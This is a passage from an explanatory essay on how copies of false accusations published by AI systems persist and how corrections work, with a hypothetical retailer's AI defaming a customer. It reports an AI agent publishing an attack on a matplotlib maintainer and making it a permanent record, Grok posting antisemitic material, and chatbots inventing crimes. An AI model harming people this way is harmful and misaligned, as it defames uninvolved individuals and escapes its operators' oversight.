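| Repost | The account that reposted it | A simple share usually disappears too, but a fresh upload stays |
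| Quotation in a news report | The publisher | Nothing, and the deletion may become part of the story |
| Search engine cache | The search engine | The copy lingers until the engine checks the page again |
| Web archive | The archive | Nothing, unless somebody asks for removal |
| Bulk scrape | Whoever ran the collecting program | Nothing |
| Training data | The company that trains the model | Nothing, if the company has already collected the page |

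People make the first three kinds of copy after reading the post. Programs make the rest and may do so before anyone has read the post, so even a quick deletion can come too late to prevent them.

Copies in training data are the hardest to find. xAI's chatbot Grok learned partly from posts on X, according to an expert interviewed for *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). If a company collected the accusation against Weil before the retailer deleted it, a model trained later might repeat it. One post among billions will probably leave no trace in the model, but a claim that appears on hundreds of pages is more likely to. A chatbot that finds the accusation by searching the web is easier to correct, because it loses the accusation when the pages disappear. A model that has learned the claim can repeat it until the company replaces the model or filters its answers.

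### The odds of removing every copy

Suppose there are 100 copies, and the retailer has a 95% chance of getting each one removed. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none remains is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

If a retailer tries to remove 100 copies and each attempt has a 95% chance of success, five copies survive on average. To have even odds of removing all 100, the retailer would need a success rate of 99.3% for each copy.

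Real removals aren't independent. A platform that recognises the handcuffs picture by its hash may delete every copy at once, and one that rejects the complaint may keep them all. The odds also differ from copy to copy, since a stranger's hard drive is much harder to reach than a large social network. These differences change the result enormously:

| How the 100 removals work | Chance that no copy remains | Average number left |
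|---|---|---|
| Each copy separately has a 95% chance of removal | 0.6% | 5 |
| Ten platforms hold ten copies each, and each has a 95% chance of removing all ten | 60% | 5 |
| One platform holds all 100 and has a 95% chance of removing them all | 95% | 5 |
| 95 copies are certain to go and five are certain to stay | 0% | 5 |

The last row is probably closest to most real incidents, because usually somebody won't or can't delete a copy. The calculation treats the number of copies as fixed, although people can make new ones from any that survive.

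The average may matter more to Weil than the chance of reaching zero. Five copies on rarely visited pages do him little harm, but one on the first page of results for his name could lose him a job.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, several months before Grok's sexualised images, xAI deleted many of the chatbot's text posts after they had already spread as screenshots.

On Friday, July 4, Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Over the weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. One new instruction was to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, xAI also updated some of the code that feeds instructions to Grok.

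For the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic material. It mocked a Jewish surname with a neo-Nazi catchphrase, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from members of the US Congress, says Grok repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday and deleted many of the posts. By that afternoon Grok seemed to have stopped giving public text answers, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. It answered only with images for a while and then stopped doing that too. Its account still carried statements. At around 6 p.m. Eastern time, one called the earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". About an hour later, another said that work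 was under way to remove them. xAI released a new version, Grok 4, the next day.

The company's explanation changed over the week. On Wednesday, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On Saturday, July 12, xAI apologised and blamed Monday's code update. Maginative, a technology news site, quotes the instructions to Grok that xAI held responsible: to "tell it like it is", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. The company said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system. The same day, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

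These causes could all have contributed, but deleting the posts made xAI's account harder to check. To tell whether Grok was echoing its users, readers would need to see what the users had written first, which a screenshot of a single reply doesn't show.

Reporters nevertheless had to rely on screenshots. Czopek quoted Grok from a collection of screenshots of deleted posts. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* says only that Grok "appeared to praise Hitler", citing screenshots of posts that had apparently been deleted. Such caution is sensible because anyone can fake a screenshot of a short post in a minute. These screenshots were believable because many people had taken them and xAI admitted that the posts were real. If xAI had denied it, journalists would have had to verify each screenshot without the original post to compare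 it with.

The press accounts don't give the number of posts xAI deleted, so it is hard to tell how much of the episode the screenshots cover. People probably saved the most shocking replies and ignored the dull ones, so the screenshots are good evidence that Grok posted a particular reply but poor evidence of how often it posted similar ones.

Microsoft had a similar experience with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, users baited Tay into posting racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft took the chatbot down and apologised, but nine years later NPR could still report what Tay had posted.

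### Shared ChatGPT conversations

xAI was trying to withdraw posts that had attracted worldwide attention. OpenAI had what looked like an easier task in the summer of 2025, when it tried to withdraw ChatGPT conversations that most people had never heard of.

ChatGPT users could share a conversation through a link and switch on an option that let search engines list the page. Many seem not to have understood what the option did. Fast Company reported on July 30 that thousands of these conversations were appearing in Google. Some were extremely private. OpenAI removed the option and began working with search engines to remove the pages from their results. It warned that some might still appear for a time because of caching, according to Search Engine Journal.

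Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that nearly 50,000 conversations disappeared from Google in one day, but its investigators then found 110,000 in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The copies were complete and stayed readable even where the original link no longer worked.

404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes another copy, a dataset someone had assembled of around 100,000 conversations that Google had listed. OpenAI didn't dispute the figure when 404 Media asked. This dataset overlaps with the other copies to an unknown extent, so the counts can't be added together.

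Conditions for removal were unusually good because OpenAI wanted the pages gone, they were all on its own website, and Google acted fast. But Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that OpenAI hadn't asked for the conversations to be excluded and that the archive would probably agree if it did. The dataset would have remained even if the archive had excluded them.

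Fortune (2025) reported in August that shared Grok conversations were also appearing in Google, and that Grok's "Share" button gave no warning that shared chats could become public. A researcher later found more than 130,000 conversations with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots on the Internet Archive, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*.

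### Asking an archive to remove a page

The Internet Archive asks people who want a page removed to send an email with four things, listed in the Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*:

- the addresses of the pages
- the period they want excluded
- the period during which they controlled the website or user account, if they did
- anything else that would help staff understand the request

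Staff then review the request, and the archive promises nothing about the outcome. It has a separate procedure for intimate images published without consent.

The question about control favours the publisher over the victim. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form counts someone as controlling a page if they held the domain name, the web hosting account, or the social media account that posted it. The retailer can show that it controlled the account that accused Weil. Weil didn't control it, so he has to send a general request and explain why the archive should remove someone else's page. Neither of them controls a stranger's repost.

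The retailer should therefore send the request itself and attach its admission that the accusation is false. It should also include the address of every version it can find, because an archive may have saved the same post under several addresses and on several dates. Each archive decides for itself, so the retailer would have to repeat the request at each one.

### What happened to the post about Scott Shambaugh

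In February 2026, an AI agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. In a second post the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it listed what it had done, including making the first post "a permanent public record".

The attack would have been hard to erase, partly because of how the agent published it. The agent saved the text in two file formats and put it in two folders of a project on GitHub, which also hosted its website. GitHub projects keep earlier versions, so if the agent had later deleted the page, the text would have stayed in the project's history unless somebody rewrote that history too. Anyone who had already copied the project would still have had the full text.

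As far as the published accounts show, nobody tried to delete the attack. The agent apologised but left it up, which Shambaugh took as a sign that no person was supervising. The operator let the agent run for another six days before coming forward anonymously. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he then asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record.

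The operator deleted the virtual machine and the server that the agent had used, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The accusation survived, but the deletion apparently destroyed the private logs that could have explained it.

Those logs could have shown who was responsible. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. Without activity records from outside GitHub, Shambaugh could only estimate the odds: 75% that the agent acted alone, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person pretended to be an AI. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could have reconstructed the full sequence of events from its own records.

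Copies of the attack spread mainly through people who were criticising it. Shambaugh quoted it at length in his reply, the AI Incident Database reproduced his reply, and news sites quoted it again. Removing the original would not have affected these copies. But their readers see the accusation next to an explanation of where it came from, so they probably do him much less harm than the original post alone.

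On Friday, February 13, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that included invented quotations from Shambaugh. One of its writers had accidentally used text from ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica removed the whole story that day, and the old link led to an error page. But the Wayback Machine had already saved a copy, and Shambaugh linked to it on The Shamblog so readers could see what the story had claimed he said.

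He later asked Ars Technica to restore the full text about him and say exactly what was wrong with it. He feared that its removal would lead readers to assume the attack on him hadn't happened, and said that some already had.

### Whom surviving copies help

Surviving copies prolong the harm to people who did nothing to cause it. NPR found that Grok had linked a woman in a video to an X account that appeared to have no connection with her, and had accused her of celebrating children's deaths in a flood. The video had been online since at least 2021, four years before the flood. Anyone who shares a screenshot of Grok's reply that includes her picture repeats the accusation, even if they only want to criticise Grok.

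The same copies preserve evidence that a company might prefer to lose. Poland announced it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's posts, and the letter from Congress came nearly two weeks after the deletions. If nobody had saved the posts, officials would have had to rely on what xAI chose to give them.

It is hard to apply one rule to all the archived ChatGPT conversations. In one, somebody in an Arabic-speaking country asked for a story criticising the president. Details in the conversation could identify the user, so keeping the page public could endanger them. In another, a user who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company asked how to get the lowest price from an indigenous community whose land the company wanted for a dam. That user also expected privacy, but the community would have good reason to want the page kept.

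The case for removing a copy is strong if the victim wants it gone, as Weil would, provided he has saved what he needs for a complaint or a lawsuit. It is much weaker if only the company wants it gone. A victim may also prefer to keep the record, as Shambaugh did.

Instead of destroying a post, a company could hide it from the public and keep a sealed copy for courts, regulators and the people it concerns. Journalists can quote an accusation without the name or picture of the person accused. Digital Digging similarly described the archived conversations without publishing their addresses. A sealed copy still requires trust in whoever holds it, so an outside body would be a better custodian than the company that made the mistake.

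### What deletion still achieves

Deleting a post can greatly reduce how many people see it, but only if it is deleted early. The best evidence comes from two simulations and one study of real posts.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, examined a year of records on illegal content that five platforms had filed in an EU database. They measured the time from posting to removal and fitted it to a simple curve:

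share of posts still online after time t = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the average delay. If τ is one day, 37% of the posts are still online after a day and 5% after three days. The estimated average was 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. For posts the platforms classed as defamation, the category closest to Weil's case, the average was 5 days on TikTok and 36 on YouTube.

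Truong and colleagues then simulated how posts spread among about 10,000 accounts in a follower network taken from Twitter. Removal cut the spread of illegal content by roughly 95–100% when the average delay was less than nine hours. With a delay of one day, it cut the number of people reached by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference.

Other research suggests the window is even shorter for posts that go viral. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* simulated a platform that removes everything about a false story. Removal within 30 minutes reduced the total number of posts by 93.8%, but removal after four hours reduced it by only 55.6%.

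Real removals on Facebook achieved less. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues followed more than two million posts from US news publishers in the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Posts collected 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. In normal times, the median removed post disappeared after 21 hours, and removal prevented only 21% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. A later round of removals, which targeted older posts, prevented less than 1%.

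| Time until removal | Estimated effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% fewer posts | Model of viral misinformation |
| 4 hours | 56% fewer posts | The same model |
| Under 9 hours on average | 95–100% less spread | Simulation by Truong and colleagues |
| 21 hours (median) | 21% less engagement | Facebook posts studied by Goldstein and colleagues |
| 1 day on average | About 60% fewer people reached | Simulation by Truong and colleagues |

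The estimates for about a day differ by a factor of three. One reason may be that large news publishers reach most of their audience quickly, while an ordinary post spreads more slowly from one small account to the next. Goldstein and colleagues checked for deletions only once a day, so they could miss posts removed within hours, and those removals are likely to have the largest effect. They also couldn't tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post.

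The simulation by Truong and colleagues is probably too optimistic for an incident like Weil's. In the simulation, a removed post disappears from every user's feed, and nobody takes screenshots or uploads the content again.

Most of the delay seems to come before anybody reports the post. Platforms told the EU that they typically act within 24 hours of a notice, which is much shorter than the delays measured from posting. An operator can watch what its own agent publishes, so it doesn't have to wait for a complaint. If the retailer checks every post that names a person, it could delete the accusation in minutes.

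Early deletion also improves the odds of removing every copy, because fewer people have had a chance to save one. Suppose one reader in 1,000 makes a copy. If 100,000 people see the accusation, there will be about 100 copies. If the retailer has a 95% chance of removing each one, its chance of removing them all is 0.6%. If it deletes the post after 5,000 people have seen it, there will be about five copies, and the chance rises to 77%. Archives and scrapers can copy a post that hardly anyone has seen, so the retailer should look for their copies even if it deletes the post early.

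## Correcting the record when copies remain

If a few copies of the accusation against Jonas Weil stay up whatever the furniture retailer does, the retailer can still try to change what people believe when they come across one. It has five main options:

| Measure | Whom it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the original address | People who follow an old link | Misses anyone who saw only a screenshot |
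| Public statement | Followers, journalists and people who search for Weil's name | Spreads the accusation to people who had never heard it |
| Direct messages | The 40 customers who got the email | Works only if the retailer knows who received the accusation |
| Labels on copies | Readers of the labelled copy | Needs the cooperation of whoever hosts it |
| Payment or a court remedy | Weil | Slow, and doesn't by itself change anyone's mind |

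The direct messages should go out first, because the mail server's records show exactly who received the accusation. The retailer should ask Weil before publishing a public statement, because if few people saw the post, he may prefer a statement without his full name, or none at all.

Deleting the post can make its false accusation harder to correct, because anyone who follows a link from a repost will reach an error page instead of a correction. On its own website, the retailer can put the correction at the old address. On a social network it usually can't, so it should post the correction from the same account and send the link to everyone who reposted the accusation.

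### What a correction should contain

A usable correction names the false claim, states what is true, and stays where people can find it. The one about Weil might read:

> On March 3 our AI system published a post accusing Jonas Weil of refund fraud. The accusation is false. Mr Weil asked for a refund he was entitled to, and our system misread his request. It also generated the picture of him in handcuffs. Nobody has arrested him, and he is a customer in good standing.

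A company might prefer to announce that it has "removed content that did not meet our standards". Someone with a screenshot of the accusation couldn't tell from that sentence that the accusation was wrong, or even that the announcement was about Weil.

Ars Technica's correction of its story with invented quotations from Scott Shambaugh was fairly good, but it came late. The site withdrew the story on the day it appeared, according to 404 Media, or two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, did not publish a note until the Sunday afternoon. He wrote that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and reported that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

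But the note replaced the article, and the fullest explanation of the mistake was on a different website, where the writer responsible described rushing to finish the story while ill.

### Deloitte's corrected report

The consultancy Deloitte had to correct a whole report. Australia's employment department had commissioned it to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report, dated July 4, 2025, cited works that don't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show how the correction came about:

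- **August 22:** The department forwards a journalist's questions about false references and asks Deloitte to answer the same day.
- **September 2:** Deloitte tells Australia's finance department that it used generative AI to format citations and summarise a legal case, and that this probably contributed to the errors.
- **September 8:** The employment department objects that Deloitte never told it about this cause. It asks for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back.
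- **September 26:** Deloitte delivers a corrected report and a letter describing the changes.
- **October 3:** The department publishes the new version, "quietly" according to Fortune (2025).

NDTV reported that the new version dropped more than a dozen fictitious references and footnotes. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte also repaid the instalment, about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

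Deloitte's letter states that the changes don't affect the report's findings. The only AI use it describes is the analysis of computer code, which the department had approved. It doesn't mention that AI had probably contributed to the false citations. Deloitte also sent the department copies with every change marked, which readers of the July version needed most, but it sent them under the subject line "Not for distribution".

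Replacing a false citation can also leave a claim without support. According to the academic who found the errors, Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney under an invented title to justify a design principle. The real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Readers need to see the remaining evidence to judge whether a finding still holds after such a correction.

The refund compensated the department, which had paid for the report, but did nothing for Lisa Burton Crawford, a scholar whom the report had credited with two books she never wrote.

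### How far corrections change beliefs

Corrections usually work, but not completely. Psychologists call the lingering influence of the false information the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and then learn that this was wrong. Many still mention the materials when a researcher asks why the fire spread so fast.

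*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes one explanation, that a bare retraction leaves a gap in the story and people prefer a wrong cause to none. Supplying another cause, such as arson, can eliminate the effect, so the retailer has good reason to explain that its system misread a refund request.

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. After a correction, the false claim still had a small effect, with a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well when that source had seemed credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when the correction was delayed.

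The retailer should therefore sign the correction itself and send it quickly. The correction starts at a disadvantage because customers may well assume that a shop knows who has defrauded it.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) traced this result to pooling two different measures.

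Suppose people rate their suspicion of Weil from 0 to 10:

| Group | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Never saw the accusation | 2 |
| Saw the accusation | 6 |
| Saw the accusation and the correction | 4 |

The correction removed two points of suspicion and left two. The 2023 analysis counted suspicion removed as positive and suspicion remaining as negative, so these would average zero. A score of zero can therefore mean that a correction undid half the damage.

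Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the pooling as a measure of whether a correction fully overcomes the misinformation, and say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. Taken alone, the effect of corrections in their data was 0.39 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who read a correction believe the claim less than the average person who didn't read one. The true effect may be smaller, because the published studies included suspiciously few failed corrections. But an earlier meta-analysis that wasn't limited to science found a much larger effect, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations.

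### Corrected accusations against a person

Most of this research concerns events or scientific claims, and the evidence on accusations against individuals is mixed. Mickelberg and colleagues showed people 27 statements about an invented man called John. One was damaging, such as a claim that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later saw a message retracting it. In two of three experiments, people disregarded the retracted statement completely, but in the third they still thought worse of John.

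Earlier studies found lasting damage in some cases, such as when the accusation was about a politician from the opposing party. A retracted claim may keep influencing people when it fits what they already believe, though Mickelberg's team had tested related information about John before and found no lasting effect. John was also a stranger in a psychology experiment, and nobody had to decide whether to employ him.

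van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, come closer to Weil's situation. In two experiments, with 263 and 429 participants, people read a news article about an invented fraud, and some then read a correction. The correction reduced their belief in the fraud more than it reduced what they had concluded about the person's character.

This is partly reasonable, because learning that Weil didn't commit this fraud doesn't prove that he is honest. A reader can accept the correction and still be suspicious of him, so the draft adds that he is a customer in good standing. That may help only a little, because the same pattern appeared with every correction format in the second experiment.

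### Retracted papers that scientists keep citing

In these experiments, researchers make sure people see the correction. Scientific publishing shows what happens when readers have to find corrections themselves. Conditions there are better than Weil's would be, because journals publish formal retraction notices and public databases collect them.

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Publicity seems to make acknowledgment more likely. The study cites an analysis of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, which its journal fully retracted in 2010. The share of citations acknowledging that the journal had retracted all or part of the paper rose from 38% between 2005 and 2010 to 72% between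 2011 and 2018.

Whether a retraction reduces citations is less clear. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Citations peaked about four to five years after publication and then declined, whether or not the journal had published a warning. But the warnings appeared five years after publication on average, when citations would have soon fallen anyway, so the study can't show what a prompt retraction would do. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites other evidence that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction.

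Corrections also spread slowly to places that rely on the original. Wikipedia's volunteers took a median of 228 days to fix a citation to a retracted paper in the physical sciences and 2,720 days, more than seven years, in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. If a local news site or an online list of fraudsters had repeated the accusation against Weil, the retailer would need to write to each publisher, because nobody there is likely to check for a correction.

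### Whether chatbots notice a correction

Someone who asks a chatbot about Weil may never see the retailer's notice, and tests with retracted papers suggest that the chatbot may not mention it.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models had no internet access, and in 82% to 88% of cases they wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. They often explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied only on the abstract. They wrongly described sound papers as retracted in about 0.1% of answers about those papers.

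Internet access doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research didn't do so for any paper. Current models may well do better.

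Such mistakes happen partly because the training data often lacks the correction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that one public collection of scientific texts for training models contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

Gracia also tested whether models can recognise a correction. Five models were given two versions of a passage of EU law, one with an error and one with the official correction, and had to choose the version that applied. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label showing which was the correction, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time.

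The labelled task was easy, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, but the practical lesson is still sensible. The retailer should include the word "correction", the notice's date, and the original post's date and address in the text of its notice, so software that finds both the notice and the post can tell which is current.

### A model that keeps repeating a false claim

Sometimes there is no original post to correct, because the model made the claim up. For example, ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The answer gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

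If a chatbot started repeating that Weil was a fraudster, its provider could filter his name, give the model a correct source, or retrain it.

A name filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that mentions Weil. The provider can switch it on quickly without changing the model. But it also blocks answers about every other Jonas Weil, and it blocks the correction along with the accusation. A narrower filter could block only answers where his name appears near the word "fraud", though it might then block the sentence "Jonas Weil did not commit fraud". Either filter would miss an answer that identified him by his street and his job. A filter also has no effect on copies of a downloadable model that other people run.

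Giving the model a correct source means making sure it finds the retailer's notice when someone asks about Weil. This leaves true information available, and the provider can update it at any time. The approach fails when the model answers without searching, as in Thelwall's test, or finds the accusation but not the notice.

Retraining is meant to remove the claim from the model itself. A provider would usually do this by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. Retraining could change answers that a filter misses, but its success is hard to confirm because the model may give a different answer each time. Suppose the retrained model still accuses Weil in one answer out of 1,000. A tester who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the accusation. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 answers without it,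 and would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

A provider could combine these measures by filtering the claim on the first day, adding the source once the notice is online, and including the case in its next model's training.

### Complaints and lawsuits

In March 2025, noyb (2025), a European privacy group, filed a complaint against OpenAI on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be accurate. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model. OpenAI has since updated the model to correct the claim, but noyb argues that the false information may still be in the training data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

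Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the complaint, and noyb still listed it as pending about 20 months after filing. An earlier complaint, about inaccurate data and OpenAI's failure to give a person access to that data, also went to Ireland and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

Ireland has these cases because OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024. Under EU rules, the authority in the country where a company is based takes the lead on complaints from across the EU. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that this change may have absorbed or frozen other countries' investigations of ChatGPT. Whoever decides Holmen's case may also have to settle whether an invented claim is personal data. Jansen says that depends on whether the claim appears factual or fictional.

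US defamation law raises a different obstacle, which is proving that the false claim did damage. The radio host Mark Walters failed to prove this in his suit against OpenAI. Holmen's complaint is about whether the data was accurate, so it doesn't depend in the same way on finding a reader who believed the answer.

Weil would probably have a stronger claim against the retailer than Walters had against OpenAI. The retailer published the accusation and emailed it to 40 people, some of whom may have believed it, and Weil can point to the delivery contractor that cancelled his order. If they settle, he should ask for more than money. The retailer could agree to write to any publisher or search engine he names, and to keep the correction at a fixed address for ten years.
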